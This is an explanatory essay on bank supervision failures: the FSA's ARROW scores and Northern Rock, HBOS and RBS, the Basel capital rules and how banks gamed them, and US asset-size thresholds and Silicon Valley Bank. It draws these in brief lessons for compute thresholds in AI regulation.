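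That priority determined how closely the FSA supervised a firm. In the early version of ARROW, as the actuary Louise Pryor describes it, firms fell into four categories, from A, with a "close and continuous" relationship, to D, with little or no individual contact. Large groups had a full assessment every two or three years and a desk-based review in between. For some firms, a panel of colleagues and managers checked the rating and the staff time that went with it. The FSA then wrote to the firm and, if it had found serious risks, included a list of problems to fix, called a risk mitigation programme. Between assessments, the supervisors of large firms were supposed to meet managers regularly.

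Supervisory teams were small. In January 2005 a team of seven supervised HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, along with two other financial groups. About 5.5 of the seven posts covered HBOS, including two for its insurance business and joint ventures.

### Northern Rock under ARROW

Northern Rock was a mortgage bank from the north-east of England. Over the ten years to 2007 it grew into the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). It attracted borrowers with competitive prices, but savers' deposits did not cover all its loans, so it also borrowed from other banks and from investors. This wholesale borrowing supplied 72 percent of its funding, according to the trade article *Northern Rock fallout continues* (2007).

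A bank funded in this way can hold good mortgages worth more than its debts and still run out of cash if its lenders decline to renew their loans. Northern Rock's lenders declined to renew theirs in August 2007. On the evening of 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and by the next day customers were queuing outside its branches.

Northern Rock's published accounts showed its growth and sources of funding. The FSA recognised the bank's size and regulated it as a high-impact firm, as the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) records.

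The FSA last fully assessed Northern Rock in February 2006, a month before the revised version of ARROW came in. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the supervision team proposed a gap of two years before the next assessment and managers chose three. *Risk lessons from the FSA* (CFO, 2008) describes this as the lightest regime the FSA offered. The FSA also set no risk mitigation programme for Northern Rock, and *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that it was the only high-impact firm without one. The probability half of the bank's score was presumably low, since supervisors would hardly have treated a large bank this way unless they thought it very unlikely to fail.

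The FSA's internal auditors later reviewed the supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and the FSA published a summary of their report in March 2008. Their findings help explain the panel's decision. Nobody had given the panel an analysis of the bank's growth targets, narrow profit margins or reliance on wholesale funding, and the FSA did not require supervisors to do any financial analysis. The panel saw the conclusions of earlier meetings with the bank but no record of the discussions, according to a trade column reprinted in EMAG's *Media stories*.

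The panel was ARROW's main check on a score that might be too lenient, but it could hardly test the opinion behind the score when that opinion was its only information.

Supervisors then had little contact with the bank. Moore reports eight meetings in the 31 months that the auditors reviewed. Five were on a single day, 30 April 2007, and two were by telephone. The auditors found few records of the April meetings. The five largest retail banks had an average of 43 meetings. Those banks were much bigger and more complicated, which would justify some of the difference, but three contacts a year is hard to reconcile with "close and continuous" supervision. Pollock reports that the team had misunderstood the phrase.

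According to The CFO, none of the three heads of department responsible for Northern Rock over the period met its senior management. Their division was also dealing with the takeover of Abbey, rival bids by Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) for the Dutch bank ABN Amro, Standard Life's conversion into a shareholder-owned company, and new international capital rules known as Basel II. The impact score had put Northern Rock on the list of firms that mattered, but staff seem to have given their time to whichever firms on it were keeping them busy, rather than to a bank that was quietly growing.

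### Did the FSA measure the wrong things?

The FSA may have given Northern Rock a low probability score because it worried about solvency, meaning whether a bank had enough capital to cover its losses, and worried too little about liquidity. There is good evidence for this. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, wrote in *The Turner Review* (2009) that work on the safety of banks had been heavily skewed towards the Basel II capital rules, and that liquidity had received too little attention as a result. According to the news report *FSA blasted over Northern Rock “failure”*, MPs on the Treasury Committee called the rules on bank liquidity "flawed". The FSA even approved capital relief for Northern Rock in 2007.

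A solvency measure could mislead badly, as it did for RBS. According to the FSA's 2011 report, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, RBS had the highest reported tier 1 capital ratio of the large British banks in June 2008, at 9.1 percent against an average of 8.2 percent for the others. A supervisor who ranked the banks by that ratio would have visited RBS last. But RBS was also one of the most dependent on short-term wholesale borrowing, and on 7 October it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England.

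HBOS too already relied on the wholesale markets in March 2007, when supervisors rated its liquidity risk medium low. In October, weeks after the run on Northern Rock, they raised its overall probability score to high because of its funding. Markets had got much worse in between.

That October the FSA also put HBOS, Alliance & Leicester and Bradford & Bingley on its watchlist, mainly because they were vulnerable in the same way. Within a year, the government had nationalised Bradford & Bingley and HBOS was taking emergency loans. Reliance on wholesale funding was therefore a useful warning sign once the FSA chose to use it. Three banks are too few to show how many false alarms it would have raised in normal times, when many banks relied on wholesale funding without trouble.

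Nothing in ARROW had stopped the FSA from using it earlier. The handbook's list of risks began with a firm's strategy and included its financial soundness. In January 2004, supervisors wrote to HBOS that it needed stable, varied funding and a contingency plan in case that funding failed. The letter also covered commercial property lending, and the FCA and PRA call it a reasonable early account of the risks that eventually brought HBOS down. The supervisors wrote it under the same framework that the Northern Rock panel used two years later.

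The low score for Northern Rock therefore looks more like a failure to examine the bank than a lack of anything to measure. Mayes and Wood reach a similar view of the whole affair in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode*. They conclude that the run was a surprise because of poor practical implementation, rather than because economic analysis had given the wrong guidance.

The FSA's chairman at the time, Callum McCarthy, told MPs that the consequences of the credit crunch had been "nearly impossible" to predict, according to *FSA under fire over Northern Rock*. That is a fair defence against the charge that the FSA should have foreseen August 2007, but a supervisor did not need to know when or why the markets would close to ask a bank with 72 percent wholesale funding what it would do if they did. Banks use stress tests to work out how they would fare in bad conditions. *FSA Should Have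 Focused On Northern Rock Tests* (Bradbery, 2007) reports that the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, thought the FSA should have been concerned about Northern Rock's tests because they did not allow properly for a market downturn or a liquidity crisis.

### A good score that nobody acted on

The other half of Northern Rock's score, its high impact rating, was correct. That rating alone should have led supervisors to meet the bank regularly, however safe it seemed. The first failing the auditors listed, quoted in 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008), was that the supervisory team did not follow up rigorously with the bank's managers as changing markets made its business model more vulnerable.

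Staff neglect explains the missing meetings but not the three-year gap between full assessments or the lack of a list of fixes. ARROW prescribed both for a bank judged unlikely to fail. The three-year gap probably made no difference to the run, although it looks like the worst decision. If managers had accepted the team's proposal of two years, the next full assessment would have been due in February 2008, five months after the run, so the meetings in between were the only realistic chance to catch the problem in time.

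HBOS is a better test of whether diligent staff would have been enough, because its supervisors held more than 400 scheduled meetings with the bank between January 2005 and October 2008, about twice the average for similar banks. (That period includes the crisis, so these totals are not comparable with the figure of 43 above.) Throughout 2007 the supervisors also gave HBOS a higher probability score than the average for its peers.

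In early 2004 the FSA responded to its worries about HBOS by raising the bank's required capital ratio from 9 to 9.5 percent. It removed the increase that December, after a consultants' report reassured it about the bank's risk management. The next full assessment was due in December 2006 but was delayed, partly for lack of staff. The FSA sent the letter with the results in April 2008, three years and four months after the previous one.

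By June 2006, six of the seven people on the team at the start of 2005 had left. New supervisors did not always know what their predecessors had worried about, so they could fail to notice that a problem had come up before.

Supervisors also tended to accept what HBOS told them. In September 2005 they questioned the bank about its heavy lending on commercial property, and it replied soon afterwards that its corporate division would not be "chasing deals". Lending growth sped up again from late 2006. When supervisors asked again in March 2007, the bank said the division was growing "selectively".

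The FSA made HBOS run a stress test on its property loans that included a catastrophe severe enough to bring the bank down. HBOS complained that the exercise was "over the top" and put the chance of the catastrophe at less than one in 100,000. The FSA team accepted the results without checking them, so HBOS had in effect supplied its own probability score.

HBOS's above-average score was partly luck. Much of it came from weak controls in areas such as the insurance division, while the losses that destroyed the bank were largely in corporate lending. Anyone relying on the score would have ranked HBOS correctly but inspected insurance first, and for much of the period supervisors did treat insurance as a higher priority than corporate lending.

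In 2006 the division that supervised large banks began trying to reduce the number of open items on their lists of fixes. Two items on how HBOS approved and graded its corporate loans came off the list that June, and supervisors were to follow them up in meetings and in their work on Basel II. HBOS had made some progress, but closing an item made the bank look safer on paper whether or not its loans were any better, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

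Firms also had an incentive to be agreeable, because from 2006 the FSA offered a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision to those that cooperated and kept good controls. Supervisors found the head of HBOS's corporate division more open and cooperative than the previous head. That openness may have been sincere, but a bank can cooperate with its supervisor more easily than it can shrink its loan book.

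### Would a higher score have changed anything?

In 2005 Gordon Brown promised "no inspection without justification" and "not just a light touch but a limited touch". *The Turner Review* describes a philosophy at the FSA close to this, although Turner calls "light touch" something of a caricature and says the FSA never used the term. The FSA believed that markets mostly corrected themselves and that a bank's managers were better placed than regulators to judge the risks in its business. Its lists of fixes therefore dealt more with organisation charts, systems and reporting than with whether the business itself was too risky.

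The FCA and PRA found the same at HBOS. The FSA's leaders did not regard criticising a firm's business model as part of a supervisor's job, and they warned staff not to become "shadow directors". Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 related to the safety of banks, which suggests how little it worried anyone at the top.

If the panel had given Northern Rock a high probability score in February 2006, the bank would have received a list of fixes and more visits. The fixes might well have included better reporting to the board or a contingency plan for funding. They are very unlikely to have included lending less or ending the bank's reliance on wholesale markets. The FCA and PRA think any such proposal before the summer of 2007 would probably have met extensive complaints that the FSA was harming London's competitiveness. Still, a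 contingency plan or a few months' warning for the Bank of England could have helped.

The FSA at first rejected this explanation. In a March 2008 press release, published by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock*, it placed the case at the "extreme end of the spectrum" rather than treating it as general practice. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation, which left the main responsibility with firms' own boards.

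Northern Rock did get unusually little attention from the FSA. It was the only high-impact firm without a list of fixes, and supervisors met the big banks far more often. But HBOS and RBS also failed, under what was then considered normal supervision. Turner concluded that even where the FSA carried out its approach well, it did not push hard enough for changes to risky business models.

The philosophy is therefore the best single explanation for the three banks together, though the evidence for it has a weakness. If light supervision was the problem, heavier supervision should have worked better elsewhere, but Turner compared four countries and found no clear link. American regulators kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank and were no more successful at preventing failures, while Canada supervised much as Britain did and came through relatively well. Four countries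 are too few to prove much, and Turner was arguing that the FSA needed no more staff than it already planned to hire. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that more visits would have been enough. Sants thought it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome for Northern Rock (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

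### What the size score got right

ARROW's impact scores rightly put Northern Rock, HBOS and RBS among the firms whose failure would matter most, and all three failures mattered a great deal. Even Northern Rock, the smallest of the three, needed a government guarantee of its deposits to stop the run, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. The Treasury Committee agreed that the bank had posed a risk to the whole financial system. A regulator that looked only at the chance of failure might have spent its time on small firms.

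The FSA also didn't need much insight to get this half right, because a bank's size is easy to measure, hard to disguise, and closely tied to the harm its failure would do. Training compute has similar strengths.

The FSA's impact score, which was based on size, was designed to direct supervisors' attention to large banks, not to identify which of them were in trouble. Supervisors barely looked at Northern Rock, but that was not a failure of the score.

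### What the FSA changed

The FSA announced a "supervisory enhancement programme" on the day it published the audit summary. It planned to hire 280 more staff, and it set a minimum number of supervisors for each high-impact firm and a minimum programme of meetings. It cut the longest gap allowed between full assessments of large groups from three years to two. Senior managers were to have more direct contact with the biggest firms, and supervisors had to meet large groups' external auditors and pay more attention to liquidity.

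Several of these changes guaranteed a large bank some attention because of its size, even if its supervisors thought it was safe. Under the old system, one overly optimistic judgement about probability could offset much of the effect of a correct impact score. The new minimums limited the damage from such a mistake, but also led to some unnecessary visits to banks that really were safe.

Perhaps the most promising change was a new group of specialists who would regularly review the supervision of every high-impact firm, including those with good scores. This came closer than anything previously in ARROW to checking the cases that the score had not flagged, provided that the reviewers looked at the banks' figures as well as the supervisors' paperwork.

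By 2009 Turner wanted to go further. *The Turner Review* calls the new approach "intensive supervision" and says it rests on a different philosophy. Supervisors would question business models directly, compare banks with one another, and demand more capital or liquidity if a strategy looked too risky.

The changes came too late for HBOS. In spring 2008 its supervisors read some of the corporate loan files and found that the bank's analysis was much worse than they had expected. They asked the FSA's risk specialists for a full review, but had to "beg them to do this work" because so many other banks needed attention. The specialists reported at the end of July that HBOS managed the risks of its corporate lending significantly less well than its peers, and two months later the bank was relying on emergency loans.

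## Bank capital rules, where the proxy was the limit

British supervisors used ARROW to decide how closely to watch a bank, and separate capital rules to limit how much it could lend. They could raise the requirement for a particular bank, as the FSA briefly did with HBOS, but the capital ratio itself was usually the limit. A bank could keep growing and paying dividends unless its ratio fell below the minimum, in which case it had to raise money or shrink.

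Capital is money that a bank has raised from its shareholders or kept from past profits. The bank never has to repay it, so losses fall on capital before they fall on depositors and other lenders. Banks would usually rather have less of it, because the same profit on less capital means a higher return for shareholders, and because the government may well rescue a bank that gets into trouble.

### The capital formula

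The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published its first agreement on capital in 1988. Under Basel I, as people now call it, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight:

minimum capital = 8% × (asset 1 × risk weight 1 + asset 2 × risk weight 2 + …)

The weights were a proxy for the risk that borrowers would not repay. There were only five, from 0 to 100 percent. Loans to companies were weighted at 100 percent and most home mortgages at 50 percent. A bank with £100 million of mortgages therefore had £50 million of risk-weighted assets and needed £4 million of capital. If it had lent the money to companies, it would have needed £8 million.

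Haldane and Madouros (2012) point out in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, that the agreement was only 30 pages long and that anyone could calculate the ratio with pen and paper. But because the groups were so broad, a bank needed the same capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for a loan to a shaky one, which paid more interest. The bank could therefore take more risk and earn more without getting any closer to the limit.

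Basel II, agreed in 2004, was supposed to fix this. Banks could keep using fixed weights or, with their supervisor's permission, calculate weights with their own models. For each borrower, the model estimates the probability of default within a year. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default. A standard formula then turns the estimates into a risk weight. For a company with a 0.38 percent chance of default, the simpler version gives a weight of about 65 percent, so an unsecured loan of €100 needs about €5.20 of capital instead of €8.

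German supervisors examined each risk model before a bank could use it to set capital, according to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021). The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk properly. After approval, the bank had to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults every year and adjust the model if they did not match.

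If a bank's model gives its £100 million of mortgages a weight of 15 percent instead of 50, the bank needs £1.2 million of capital instead of £4 million, even though the mortgages are the same. It can pay the other £2.8 million to its shareholders, or keep all £4 million and use it to support £333 million of mortgages. If it holds only the minimum, losses of 1.2 percent on its mortgages will wipe out its capital, compared with 4 percent before.

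### Northern Rock's approval

Early in 2007, Northern Rock was working towards approval of its own models and expected to benefit greatly from Basel II because its lending was low-risk, according to MPA's *Northern Rock reveals strong Q1 trading* (2007). The FSA approved the models on 29 June, eleven weeks before customers began queuing outside the bank's branches.

In its interim results, quoted on the blog notasheepmaybeagoat (2007), the bank attributed its higher payouts directly to the approval. It said the "benefits of Basle II" would allow a 30 percent increase in the interim dividend, and that it would in future pay out half of its underlying earnings. It also planned to buy back shares (The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*, 2007). In a statement that came with a profit warning, its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, said that the "next stage" of its strategy could now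 start and that it would keep adding high volumes of mortgages (MPA's *Rising rates blamed for profit warnings*). On 24 September, when the Treasury was already guaranteeing its deposits, the bank still planned to pay the dividend, worth about £59 million according to Your Mortgage's *Northern Rock* (2007).

The 30 percent increase accounted for only about £14 million of the £59 million, a trivial amount for a bank of that size. A few weeks of slightly higher capital would hardly have persuaded the bank's lenders to stay, and its models may even have been right about its mortgages.

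The episode is more useful as an example of what a limit leaves out. The formula covered the risk that Northern Rock's borrowers would not repay, but not the risk that its own lenders would stop funding it. Because the bank looked very safe by that formula, the rules allowed it to pay out more and lend more just before the loss of funding ruined it.

### Moving the assets but keeping the risk

The formula applies to a bank's own assets, so a bank can reduce its requirement by moving assets off its balance sheet. If the risk moves too, regulators have no reason to object. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied a very large market in which the risk stayed with the banks.

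The assets went into conduits, separate companies that banks set up and managed. A conduit bought mortgages, other loans and securities that typically lasted three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that it usually had to repay within 30 days. It then sold new paper to pay off the old. Cautious investors such as money market funds bought the paper because a bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not. By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of this paper outstanding.

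How much capital a bank needed for such a promise depended on the wording. Under a credit guarantee, the bank would pay no matter what had happened to the conduit's assets, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it would pay only if the assets were not in default. American regulators treated a liquidity guarantee as cover for a temporary shortage of cash. They required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 they required a tenth of the normal amount. For $100 million of company loans, that meant $0.8 million instead of $8 million.

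Banks then defined default so that assets would almost never officially default before investors had collected their money. The definition might depend, for example, on the share of borrowers who had fallen behind, which changes slowly, while investors could see trouble coming and collect within weeks. A liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee but required a tenth of the capital or less.

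To test whether banks were doing this to save capital, Acharya and colleagues looked at 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees. A bank one standard deviation higher on this ratio had about 40 percent less of this business than the average. They found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which saved no capital.

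Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and no bank in either country sponsored one. In the United States, growth in conduits stalled in 2001, when accounting rule-makers began reviewing them after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and picked up again after bank regulators made the lighter capital treatment permanent in July 2004. Banks that were short of equity could have differed from the others in some way that the researchers did not measure, but this evidence makes the capital saving a much better explanation than any other available.

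In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the paper, and the banks had to honour their promises. Only 2.5 percent of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value. HBOS had sponsored the largest conduit, which had $38 billion of paper at the start of 2007. Its conduits together had issued paper worth almost exactly as much as its tier 1 capital, its main cushion against losses.

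Much of the growth in conduits happened under Basel I, when banks did not choose their own risk weights. They could get round the limit without a sophisticated model because two nearly identical promises had very different capital charges.

### German banks and their default estimates

Behn and colleagues studied what happened once banks did supply their own risk estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, the 45 that had chosen the model-based approach made about half of the loans. The researchers used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, which recorded each bank's estimate of the borrower's probability of default and whether the borrower later defaulted.

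The phased introduction of Basel II allowed a useful comparison. The 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, but they also reported default estimates for the portfolios still waiting. A lower estimate reduced a bank's capital requirement only for the portfolios that had already moved, because the weights for the others were fixed.

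| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Bank's estimate sets capital | Fixed weight sets capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Where the estimate determined how much capital a bank had to hold, it was too low in all five years. Elsewhere, it was close in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. An unexpected downturn cannot explain the difference, because those years included both a recession and a recovery.

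Because the two groups might have contained different kinds of company, the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks, with one loan in each group. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital. If the bank whose estimate didn't affect capital put a company's chance of default at 1 percent, the other would typically put it between 0.71 and 0.78 percent.

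The problem was worst among the loans that looked safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the borrowers defaulted. The formula required €1.90 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have required €6.10 at the actual default rate. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates for all the model-based loans would have raised the banks' capital requirements by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

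Banks don't seem to have altered old estimates, since an existing loan's estimate barely changed when the loan moved to the new approach. The worst errors were in new loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that bankers had less reason to enter bad news about a borrower into the model, such as doubts about its managers, when doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. If so, this is an example of Goodhart's law in a model that supervisors had already tested.

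There is a more innocent explanation. Suppose that ten banks honestly assess the same company and the most optimistic one offers it the best terms. The winner's estimate will tend to be too low, even though nobody has cheated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. But banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also reported lower estimates for the same company, and the banks charged higher interest on the loans that they reported as safer. A bank that really believed its estimates would have little reason to do that. (The interest rates cover a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to work them out from company accounts.)

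The models that set capital were nevertheless slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor could have used them to decide which loans to examine first, because estimates of default risk that are too low for every borrower can still rank borrowers correctly. Setting a limit also requires the estimates themselves to be accurate.

The same banks produced the accurate estimates, so how the number was used seems to have mattered more than the bankers' ability to calculate it. But this comparison makes triage look slightly better than it is, because supervisors were still deciding whether to approve the models for the waiting portfolios, which gave the banks a good reason not to skew those estimates.

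Supervisors had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time. Their annual checks compared estimates with defaults, which should have helped them notice the problem, but with few defaults in any one portfolio, it is hard to tell whether a model is wrong or the bank was unlucky. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates. Meanwhile, the banks that used models, mostly the largest ones, increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not.

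### When the crude ratio did better

If refined weights cause so much trouble, a regulator could do without them. The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total assets and ignores how risky they are. The difference can change which of two banks looks safer:

| | Capital | Total assets | Average risk weight | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | £4m | £100m | 50% | 8% | 4% |
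| Bank B | £2m | £100m | 20% | 10% | 2% |

Bank B (invented, like Bank A) looks safer on the risk-weighted ratio but can absorb only half the losses Bank A can. That may be enough if its assets are as safe as their low risk weights imply.

Haldane and Madouros tested which ratio had better predicted failure in the financial crisis. They took about 100 banks from around the world that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of these as failures because authorities wound them up or governments had to intervene. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of the failures and the survivors were not significantly different, but the leverage ratios of the failures were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. This fits the case of RBS, which failed with the highest tier 1 ratio of the large British banks.

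The result is striking for such a simple measure, but it doesn't show that a regulator could have picked out the banks that would fail. Among the large banks in Acharya and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation of leverage ratios was 2.6 percentage points. If the spread was similar among the banks behind this result, a randomly chosen failed bank would have had a lower ratio than a randomly chosen survivor only about 63 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the CQC's hospital scores was 54 percent. The result also comes from a single crisis, in which banks failed together, and whether some banks counted as failures depended on which governments chose to step in.

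The most awkward evidence comes from the same speech. Haldane and Madouros repeated the test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. This time the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not.

They suggest that risk weights may work better for small banks with simple businesses, or that the leverage ratio may have done badly because American banks already had to meet one. A bank that needs the same capital for every asset has a reason to choose riskier assets, and the leverage ratio would not show that it had.

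Another of their tests counts somewhat against the first explanation, because the more complicated measure was not better even for simple banks. They tried to predict which of the American banks would fail using five indicators together, covering capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted this model to only 100 banks and used it on others, it did worse than any of the five indicators alone. Even when fitted to 1,000 banks, it did worse than liquidity alone.

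The second explanation would mean that the leverage ratio did well among the giant banks partly because many of them did not have to meet it. Acharya and colleagues use the ratio in their study for much the same reason, since banks were not managing it to satisfy a regulator. Where a leverage rule did apply, banks worked around it too. Large American banks sold outside investors notes that covered the expected losses on their conduits and were worth, by one estimate, about 0.1 percent of the conduits' assets. Selling these notes took the conduits off the balance sheet and out of the leverage test, although the banks still bore almost all the risk.

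Later critics have objected mainly to using the leverage ratio as a limit. The BSA, the trade body for Britain's building societies, wanted it to be a cross-check on risk-weighted capital instead of a parallel set of requirements. Its members mostly make mortgages, which have low risk weights, so they had a lot to lose from a ratio that ignores risk. But the Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, similarly argues that when the leverage ratio is the rule that actually constrains a bank, it discourages safe activities such as holding government bonds, because these need as much capital as risky ones. American regulators have changed the rule for the largest banks so that it serves mainly as a backstop.

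A refined measure gives firms many numbers to adjust, and supervisors may not notice the adjustments for years. A crude measure can predict better and is harder to manipulate, but once it becomes a limit, firms have a reason to move towards whatever it leaves out. A cap on training compute would be a crude limit, so developers would have good reason to look for dangerous or valuable abilities that take few operations to train.

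### The output floor

The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, combines the two approaches with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If a bank's only assets were £100 million of mortgages with a standard weight of 50 percent, the floor would be £36.25 million. The bank would need £2.9 million of capital even if the requirement under its own model were £1.2 million. A bank can still reduce its requirement by understating risk in its estimates, but only down to the floor. Once the floor applies, the requirement depends on the standard weights and does not reflect any risks those weights leave out.

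The European Union began phasing in the floor in January 2025, and Britain postponed its start to January 2027. American regulators replaced their 2023 proposal with a new set of proposals in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The Federal Reserve says banks would use a single set of risk-based calculations under the new proposals, so a floor seems to have little purpose there. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted in May that the plan had no deadline. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

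## Asset-size lines for American banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American regulators also sort banks by total assets with no adjustment for risk, a much cruder measure than the capital ratio. A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it owns, and banks report the total to regulators every quarter. A bank takes on extra duties when its assets pass a set dollar amount. That dollar line is probably the closest match in finance to a compute threshold.

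In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $212 billion of assets, failed two days after announcing a loss. Five years earlier, Congress had raised the main asset-size line from $50 billion to $250 billion. People have argued since the failure about whether the higher line contributed to it.

### What begins at each line

Congress set the asset-size lines in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes the rules that began at $10 billion in assets: examinations by a new consumer protection agency, annual stress tests, and a cap on the fees a bank collects when customers pay by debit card. Banks with at least $50 billion faced "enhanced prudential standards", which were stricter rules on capital, liquidity, stress testing and planning for their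 own failure.

Bargaining helped set the numbers. Congress reportedly raised the asset line for the fee cap from $1 billion to $10 billion to get the measure passed, according to the International Center for Law and Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, which is critical of such lines.

The 2018 law raised the $50 billion line to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the stricter standards to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted banks above $100 billion into four categories by size and four other indicators, such as short-term wholesale funding. Silicon Valley Bank later entered Category IV, which had the lightest requirements.

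The Fed also assigned its examiners by asset size, with separate groups for banks below $10 billion, from $10 billion to $100 billion, and above $100 billion. The very largest banks had their own group. A bank's size therefore determined both which rules it had to follow and how closely the Fed examined it.

### Banks just below a line

If crossing an asset-size line is expensive, some banks will stay just below it, which economists call bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the number of banks of each size, leaving out sizes close to the line, and count how many more banks are just below the line than the curve predicts. Suppose the curve predicts 12 banks with $9 billion to $10 billion of assets and 10 with $10 billion to $11 billion. If the actual numbers are 17 and 5, about five banks seem to be deliberately keeping their assets below $10 billion.

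Bunching can also be used to estimate what the duties cost. Suppose a bank that would otherwise grow to $10.6 billion loses $2 million of profit a year by staying under $10 billion, while a bank that would otherwise grow to $11 billion loses $5 million. If the first bank stays below the line and the second crosses it, the duties probably cost between $2 million and $5 million a year.

Alvero, Xiao and Ando (2022) used this approach to estimate the cost of Dodd-Frank. They analysed 19 years of bank reports and found bunching below both $10 billion and $50 billion, according to a summary from Columbia Business School. They found none before Dodd-Frank, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are equally round numbers with no legal meaning, so the rules very likely caused the bunching. For a bank with $50 billion of assets, they put the cost at 0.52 percent of average annual profit. If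 such a bank earned 1 percent on its assets, that would be $2.6 million a year. The International Center for Law and Economics cites research with a similar figure of $4.16 million. Both are much less than the costs banks tend to report, but banks want the lines moved and so have a reason to report high costs.

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks close to a line also increased their assets and loans more slowly than others. Some waited to cross until they could do it with a big merger, so that they had much more business to help pay for the new duties. Others may have avoided mergers altogether. According to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), an account of a Reuters report in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, banks with $50 billion to $700 billion of assets announced only 33 takeovers of other banks in the past decade, although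 there are many other reasons not to buy a bank.

When the lines moved in 2018 and 2019, the bunching of banks at $50 billion shrank, and bunching appeared just below $100 billion and $250 billion.

A bank that stays at $9.9 billion in assets to avoid crossing a $10 billion line is smaller than it would have been, and its failure would do less harm. But firms can also stay below a line without reducing the activity it is meant to cover. The International Center for Law and Economics describes financial technology firms that spread their customers' deposits over several partner banks, each below $10 billion, to avoid the cap on card fees.

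Asset-size lines can also hurt banks' customers. An older line of $250 million determined which banks counted as small under a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Research described on LexBlog found that, from 1995, banks just below the line held back their growth and their rejection rate for loans to people with low and moderate incomes rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points.

### Silicon Valley Bank

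Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 instead of bunching below an asset-size line. It served technology companies and their investors, who had a lot of cash when interest rates were low, and it put most of the new deposits into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their money.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and said it needed new capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

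The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure in April 2023. Its chapter on regulation compares the rules that applied to the bank with those that would have applied if Congress and the Fed had left the old ones in place:

| Requirement | Old rules | Actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
| The bank's own liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly, from July 2022 |
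| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version | None until late 2023, then a reduced version |
| Unrealised losses on securities available for sale | Count against capital | Bank could leave them out |

Much of the delay came from the phase-in. The bank's average assets passed $100 billion in 2021, about two years before it failed, so the threshold did identify it. But the rules allowed long transition periods, and the bank failed before its first stress test by the Fed.

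### What the supervisors already knew

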